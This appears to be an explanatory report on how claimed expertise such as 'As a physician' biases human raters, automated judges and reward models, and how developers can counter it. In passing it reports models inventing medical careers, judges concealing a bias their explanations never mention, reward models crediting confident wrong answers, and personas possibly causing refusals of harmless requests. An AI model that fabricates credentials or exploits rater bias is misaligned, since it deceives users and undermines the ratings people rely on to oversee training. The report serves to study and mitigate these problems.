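Tone had the largest effect, and firm claims caused the most errors. The physicians' experience came next, and the model's persona mattered least. The "medical expert AI" persona resisted false claims somewhat better than the assistant persona did, mainly among commercial models such as GPT-4o. In the smaller open models, the persona made little difference.

An expert role may therefore make some models a little less deferential. But the models Lim and colleagues tested were answering questions, not judging answers. Every prompt also assigned a role, so the gap could equally mean that the word "assistant" made the models more deferential.

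### False statements with a senior doctor's approval

The largest test of endorsements is *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). In it, 20 models had to say whether medical texts containing a fabricated claim were correct, so the share they accepted is a false approval rate.

According to Science-Based Medicine, the models accepted 32% of the false claims when the prompt was neutral. When the prompt included an endorsement from a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience, the rate rose to 34.6%, according to Medical Brief. Most of the other persuasive framings, such as an appeal to popularity, lowered the rate.

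An increase of under three points is much smaller than the losses in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, and prompt wording may explain some of the increase. In the published examples, the question in the neutral prompt is whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the question in the endorsed prompt is whether the statement is correct. A model that tends to answer yes would accept more false claims with the endorsed prompt, even if it didn't mention a clinician.

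The type of text mattered far more than the endorsement. The models accepted 46% of the false claims in hospital discharge notes but only 9% of those in posts from Reddit health forums. Clinical language may not explain this gap, because the false claims were probably not equally easy to spot. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) describes the material as real discharge notes and health myths from social media. A model's training data may include many corrections of a popular myth, but the model has much less information for detecting an altered detail in one patient's notes.

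The models also varied widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the fabricated claims overall, and Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%.

### A label that names an expert as the author

The nearest thing to a test of whether judges give credit for the phrase "As a physician" is an experiment with expertise labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six automated judges compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt included invented information about who wrote the texts, such as that a human expert in the field had written the first answer. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again about the same texts, so only the labels could change the verdict.

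GPT-4o was asked to choose between two factual answers, one labeled as coming from an expert and the other from an "unknown source". It chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when that answer had the expert label than when the labels were swapped. When the expert label was replaced with one that identified the writer only as human, the difference was 7 points. The 11-point gap suggests that the word "expert" matters, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 pairs, and Marioriyad and colleagues report the expert comparison only for GPT-4o.

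Labeling the authors as educated or uneducated had larger effects on some judges. Swapping the labels shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points. But as in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, there was no neutral label, so "educated" may have helped one author or "uneducated" may have hurt the other.

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the expert label, so a developer reading them would have found no sign of the bias. Some explanations did mention education. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 76% of its explanations for the factual answers, but in only 13% for the stories, where the label had a large effect.

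Marioriyad and colleagues did not sort the factual answers into right and wrong, so their results don't show whether an expert label makes a judge approve more wrong answers. The label also described the expert as human. When the labels were "human" and "language model", GPT-4o shifted 6 points toward the human label on factual answers and 16 on stories. If a judge is told that a model wrote "As a physician", it might therefore give the claim much less credit than it would give a human expert.

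### No test of "As a physician"

Nobody appears to have tested whether automated judges or reward models give an answer a higher score because it opens with "As a physician". An overview of judge biases in *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) covers expert labels, appeals to authority, reference scores and social pressure, but includes no study of answers whose author claims a credential.

For reward models, the closest findings are about stated confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated a higher numerical confidence, and could score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. A reward model that gives credit for an unsupported "I am 95% sure" might well give credit for an unsupported credential, but this is a guess.

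As with human readers, the effect could also be negative. A judge might lower the score for a false statement by an AI, particularly if the judge's instructions mention honesty.

In persona studies that use an automated judge, the expert role's score may include some credit or a penalty for claiming expertise, unless the researchers deleted such claims, as Xu, Yang and colleagues did for *ExpertPrompting*.

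The test that is missing for human raters would be cheap to run on automated judges, because it would need no participants. For a reward model, the approval bonus is the change in an answer's score when the claim of authority is added. Telling the judge in half of the trials that an AI wrote the answer would show whether the stated author affects its judgment.

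## How to keep claimed expertise from counting in ratings

A developer can take precautions against claimed expertise without knowing exactly how much weight raters and automated judges give it. Some take almost no effort, and the developer can try the more demanding ones on a sample first. They apply when the developer writes the prompt, when the model writes the answer, and when a rater or automated judge scores it.

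### Use a role for tone, not for facts

An expert role rarely makes answers more accurate, but it often changes how they read. It therefore suits requests where style matters most, such as a professional email, better than questions of fact. Even then, the developer can often ask for the style directly, as in "Start with the warning signs and explain any medical term", so that the model has no professional background to invent details about. This advice is an inference that has not been tested, because the main persona studies compared a role with no role, not with a plain request for the same tone.

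A persona can also make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of requests for harmful material. The refusal rate rose by 17.7 percentage points with the longest version of the persona and by 8.9 with the shortest. They report only refusals of harmful requests, so the persona may have made the model refuse harmless ones too.

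### Switching the persona on only where it helps

If a persona improves some answers and damages others, a developer would like to apply it selectively. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to do this. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of twelve personas.
2. It answers every question twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. The same model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer has to win both times.
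4. A small classifier, the gate, learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer will win.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, learns to imitate the winning answers without seeing the persona prompt.

When a user asks something, the gate takes h, the model's internal representation of the question after its first layer, and computes

P(persona helps) = σ(w · h)

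where w holds the gate's learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, the adapter switches on. Below that, the original model answers.

Each cell in the table gives the result with no added persona, then with the matching expert prompt, then with PRISM.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.56, 7.53, 7.76 | 8.74, 7.16, 8.99 | 7.23, 7.46, 7.76 |
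| MMLU accuracy (%) | 71.7, 69.0, 71.7 | 59.8, 58.4, 59.8 | 68.4, 46.3, 68.4 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 60.3, 67.3, 63.7 | 85.5, 87.4, 87.0 | 52.9, 62.0, 52.9 |

PRISM avoided the expert prompt's losses on MMLU, largely by answering with the original model, without the adapter. For Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. An adapter with no gate lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 4.3 points but lowered the other two models' scores by almost nothing, so the gate was clearly useful for only one of the three.

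The benefits are less certain. Llama's refusal rate with PRISM was the same as with no persona, so the whole gain from the expert prompt disappeared. Given the published error margins, Qwen's gain of 0.20 on MT-Bench could be chance, though Llama's gain of 0.53 is less likely to be. In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the gate sent 97.6% and 99.4% of requests to the original model, so the persona could improve very few answers. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

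Developers worried about claimed expertise should check step 3 most closely, because the model picks the winners there by preference, not with an answer key. If it prefers answers that sound expert, the gate will learn to switch the persona on where that makes the answer sound better. Step 5 could add to the problem, because an adapter that imitates answers beginning "As a physician" may learn to write those words without a role prompt. Hu and colleagues did not test for this. Anyone who copies the method should delete credentials from the answers before the comparison and check the winners against known answers where they exist.

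A cheaper but untested option is to have the model answer without a role and then, in a second call, rewrite the answer in the wanted tone without changing its facts. This doubles the number of calls to the model, and somebody would have to check that the facts stay the same.

### What the persona may claim

A persona can use a profession's methods and vocabulary without claiming its qualifications. A reasonable rule lets the model explain how ibuprofen affects the kidneys but forbids it to claim a medical degree, a license, patients or years of practice. Telling models they may be honest about being an AI helped with most of those in Diep's test but failed with a few, so the developer also needs to search finished answers for such claims. The search will miss some claims and wrongly flag some acceptable answers, such as a short story narrated by a surgeon that the user asked for.

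The large developers have published relevant rules, though these deal more directly with whether a model discloses that it is an AI than with whether it claims to hold a degree. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Mowshowitz quotes the rule on personas from Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under this rule, Claude must not lead someone to believe they are talking to a person, and it must not deny being an AI when a user sincerely wants to know, even if it is playing a different AI persona.

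The second half of the rule doesn't help a man who asks about ibuprofen but never asks whether he is talking to an AI. The first half could cover "As a physician", but only where the phrase would make a reader think a human doctor is answering. If the chat window is clearly marked as an AI, a false credential might not break the rule on personas, although it would fit poorly with Anthropic's broader aim that Claude be honest.

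OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It groups the guidance under five values. One, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, care, includes following relevant professional norms. An August update had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

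Inventing a surgical residency is hard to reconcile with these broad values. But a user who asks for a doctor character has requested a performance. The values don't settle whether it still counts as a performance when the developer requested the character and the user can't see that request.

In an example from the 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks whether the model's hidden instructions contain a certain word. The model may decline to answer, but it should not falsely reply "No". This suggests that a chatbot may keep its physician prompt confidential but should not invent a medical education to protect it. However, that version did allow a lie as a last resort, when nothing else would protect confidential instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in both philosophy and practice.

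Models also don't always follow their company's published rules. When OpenAI tested how well its models followed the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. That score covers the whole document, so compliance on credentials could be better or worse. Neither company's rules apply to the downloadable models that invented careers in Diep's test.

In health care, claimed expertise is now a legal matter as well as one of company policy. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's professional licensing boards can act against the companies that develop or deploy such systems, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. The law is aimed at phrases such as "As a physician" in a chatbot's answer. A hidden role prompt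 seems less of a legal risk because the user never reads it, but it becomes one once it leads the model to repeat the title. The law does not cover chatbots that claim to be lawyers or financial advisers.

### What raters should see

The simplest protection is to delete claimed credentials before anyone rates the answers, as Xu, Yang and colleagues did for *ExpertPrompting*. This takes little work, and a rater who never sees "As a physician" cannot give credit for it. Labels such as "AI doctor" should be removed too.

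The developer could instead add the same claim to both answers in a comparison. This works only if the claim helps both equally, and it does nothing for raters who approve answers one at a time, so deleting the claim is usually better.

However, if the reward model learns only from answers with credentials deleted, nobody knows how it will score a credential that the language model writes during training. The same filter should therefore clean each answer before the reward model scores it. The claim then won't affect the score, so a model that already claims credentials may keep doing so. Stopping it would take a separate penalty for false credentials, and a crude penalty could push the model toward subtler claims, such as "in our clinic we often see this". This is all reasoning about how training works, and no published experiment has tested it on credentials.

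Raters should also score correctness first, separately from style. A single overall score can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other, much as Xiao and colleagues' averages hid a gain in depth and a loss of clarity. With separate scores, the developer can rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of style. Separate scoring makes each rating take longer. It also won't help a rater who doesn't know, for example, the right dose of a drug, since the claimed credential could influence the correctness score as easily as the overall one.

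That rater needs a reference answer, and the evidence on this point is better. After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. The table shows the effect on trust.

| | Before the correct answer | After the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trust in right answers over wrong ones (standard deviations) | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Did the type of confidence or source sign affect trust? | Yes, slightly | No significant effect |

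Correctness affected the ratings far more than presentation did, which is what a developer wants. But the participants were told whether the answer was right, as well as being shown the correct answer. A rater who has only a reference answer must compare the two texts and may miss a difference, so the real benefit will be smaller. Reference answers are also expensive, because a qualified person has to write them, and a mistake in one will affect every rating based on it.

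Where no reference exists, raters need time to look things up and an instruction to do so, because people do not check consistently on their own. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, of whom 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. More time does not guarantee accurate ratings, though. Wen and colleagues' raters used all of their three minutes and still approved many wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether ten minutes would have been enough.

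### An audit, from the table to a decision

A developer can test its own raters by mixing right and wrong test answers into their ordinary work. Each answer comes in three versions: one plain, one with a friendly opening sentence, and one with a sentence of the same length that includes "As a physician". Suppose a company does this for 300 medical questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each, which makes six versions per question. Each of 300 raters judges six different questions, one in each version, so that every version of every question gets one verdict.

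These invented results show how many answers the raters approved, out of 300 in each cell.

| | Plain | Friendly opening | "As a physician" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers approved** | 246 (82%) | 249 (83%) | 255 (85%) |
| **Wrong answers approved** | 105 (35%) | 108 (36%) | 141 (47%) |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because both versions have an extra sentence. The claimed credential raised the false approval rate by 11 points (95% range about 3 to 19) and approval of right answers by 2 points (about −4 to 8). The credential therefore does harm, and the friendly sentence has little effect.

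The company can start deleting credentials without this result, because deleting them takes little work. The audit helps with two decisions that take more work to carry out.

The company has to decide what to do with its old ratings. Suppose it has 40,000 stored comparisons, and in 3,000 of them only one of the two answers claims a credential. The claim is most likely to have biased those 3,000, and an 11-point effect justifies paying to have them rated again with the claims removed. The company can leave the other 37,000 alone, because in those either both answers claim a credential, so the effects roughly cancel out, or neither does.

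The company must also decide whether to pay for reference answers. Deleting the credential would lower the false approval rate only from 47% to about 35%, and ratings from raters who approve a third of wrong medical answers are not safe to train on. The company should have pharmacists write reference answers for 100 of the questions, repeat the audit on those, and pay for the rest only if false approvals fall sharply.

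If the result had been unclear, with a range from −4 to 12 points, the audit would not have shown that the claim was harmless, because a 12-point increase would still have been possible. The company would have needed more raters before deciding to keep its old comparisons.

The company has to remove the planted answers from the data before training, or its reward model will be trained on deliberate mistakes. It also needs to repeat the audit when the raters, subjects or instructions change.

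### Correcting automated judges

The obvious first step is to remove phrases like "As a physician" from answers before an automated judge sees them, as can be done for human raters. Invented references and scholarly vocabulary are harder to remove because they run through the whole answer. For these, Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that need no training. In the first, they added a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt. In the second, called self-debiasing, the judge gave its verdict, reviewed it for signs of bias, then decided again. They also tried an outside critic, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four different biases.

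The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer when the wrong one had invented references.

| Judge | No remedy | Warning beforehand | Self-debiasing | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. Yin and colleagues think a warning makes the judge discount the references before it reaches a verdict, whereas in a later review it has to find fault with a verdict it has already reached. Judging by the overall scores, the warning also turned about three of Claude's right verdicts into wrong ones.

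Review instructions need to name the possible biases. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias", accuracy reached only 80.8%. Giving it a list of seven biases to consider raised accuracy to 84.4%, the same as in the targeted review.

Across all seven biases, however, self-debiasing was the more dependable remedy. It improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while a warning about fancy formatting slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on that bias. The main drawback of self-debiasing is that it needs extra passes. A developer could use both remedies together, but nobody has published results on this.

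In every pair behind these figures, the answer with references was the wrong one, so a judge that rejected any answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing never turned a right verdict into a wrong one, but their test could not have shown whether it made the judge too quick to reject answers with references. A fairer test would include pairs in which the right answer cites a real source and the wrong one cites nothing.

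Developers should also test whether claimed credentials change a judge model's scores. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model grading a student's proof should give it the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By the same standard, an answer about ibuprofen should get the same correctness score with and without "As a physician". If it doesn't, the developer can warn the judge about credentials and run the test again.

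### When the correction goes too far

Raters who are warned about claimed expertise can easily become prejudiced against expert answers. Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question reads, "As a physician, I would avoid daily use, because the combination can harm your kidneys, especially if you also take a diuretic." The words "As a physician" are worthless as evidence. The detail about diuretics is the most useful part of the answer, and a rater can look it up, but a rule that marks down technical language would penalize it.

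Raters can avoid this by deleting the credential and judging what remains. In this example, nearly all of the answer remains. If the answer had instead been "In my experience, patients do fine on it", only "patients do fine on it" would remain, and the rater would see that nothing supports it.

Some claimed credentials are true. If a named physician has reviewed a chatbot's answer, saying so is honest and gives the user something to check. Raters should still judge the answer without seeing the physician's name.

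Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't, but also more likely to reject correct answers. Any audit of a warning therefore has to count how many correct answers raters reject as well as how many wrong ones they approve. Some of the correct answers planted in the audit should be as technical as a good specialist would make them.

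Suppose a warning to raters lowers the false approval rate from 47% to 37%, but also lowers approval of right answers from 85% to 75%. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, the warning makes raters reject two more wrong answers and eight more right ones. The warning is worth using only if approving a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for drug doses, but it almost certainly isn't for advice on watering a snake plant.
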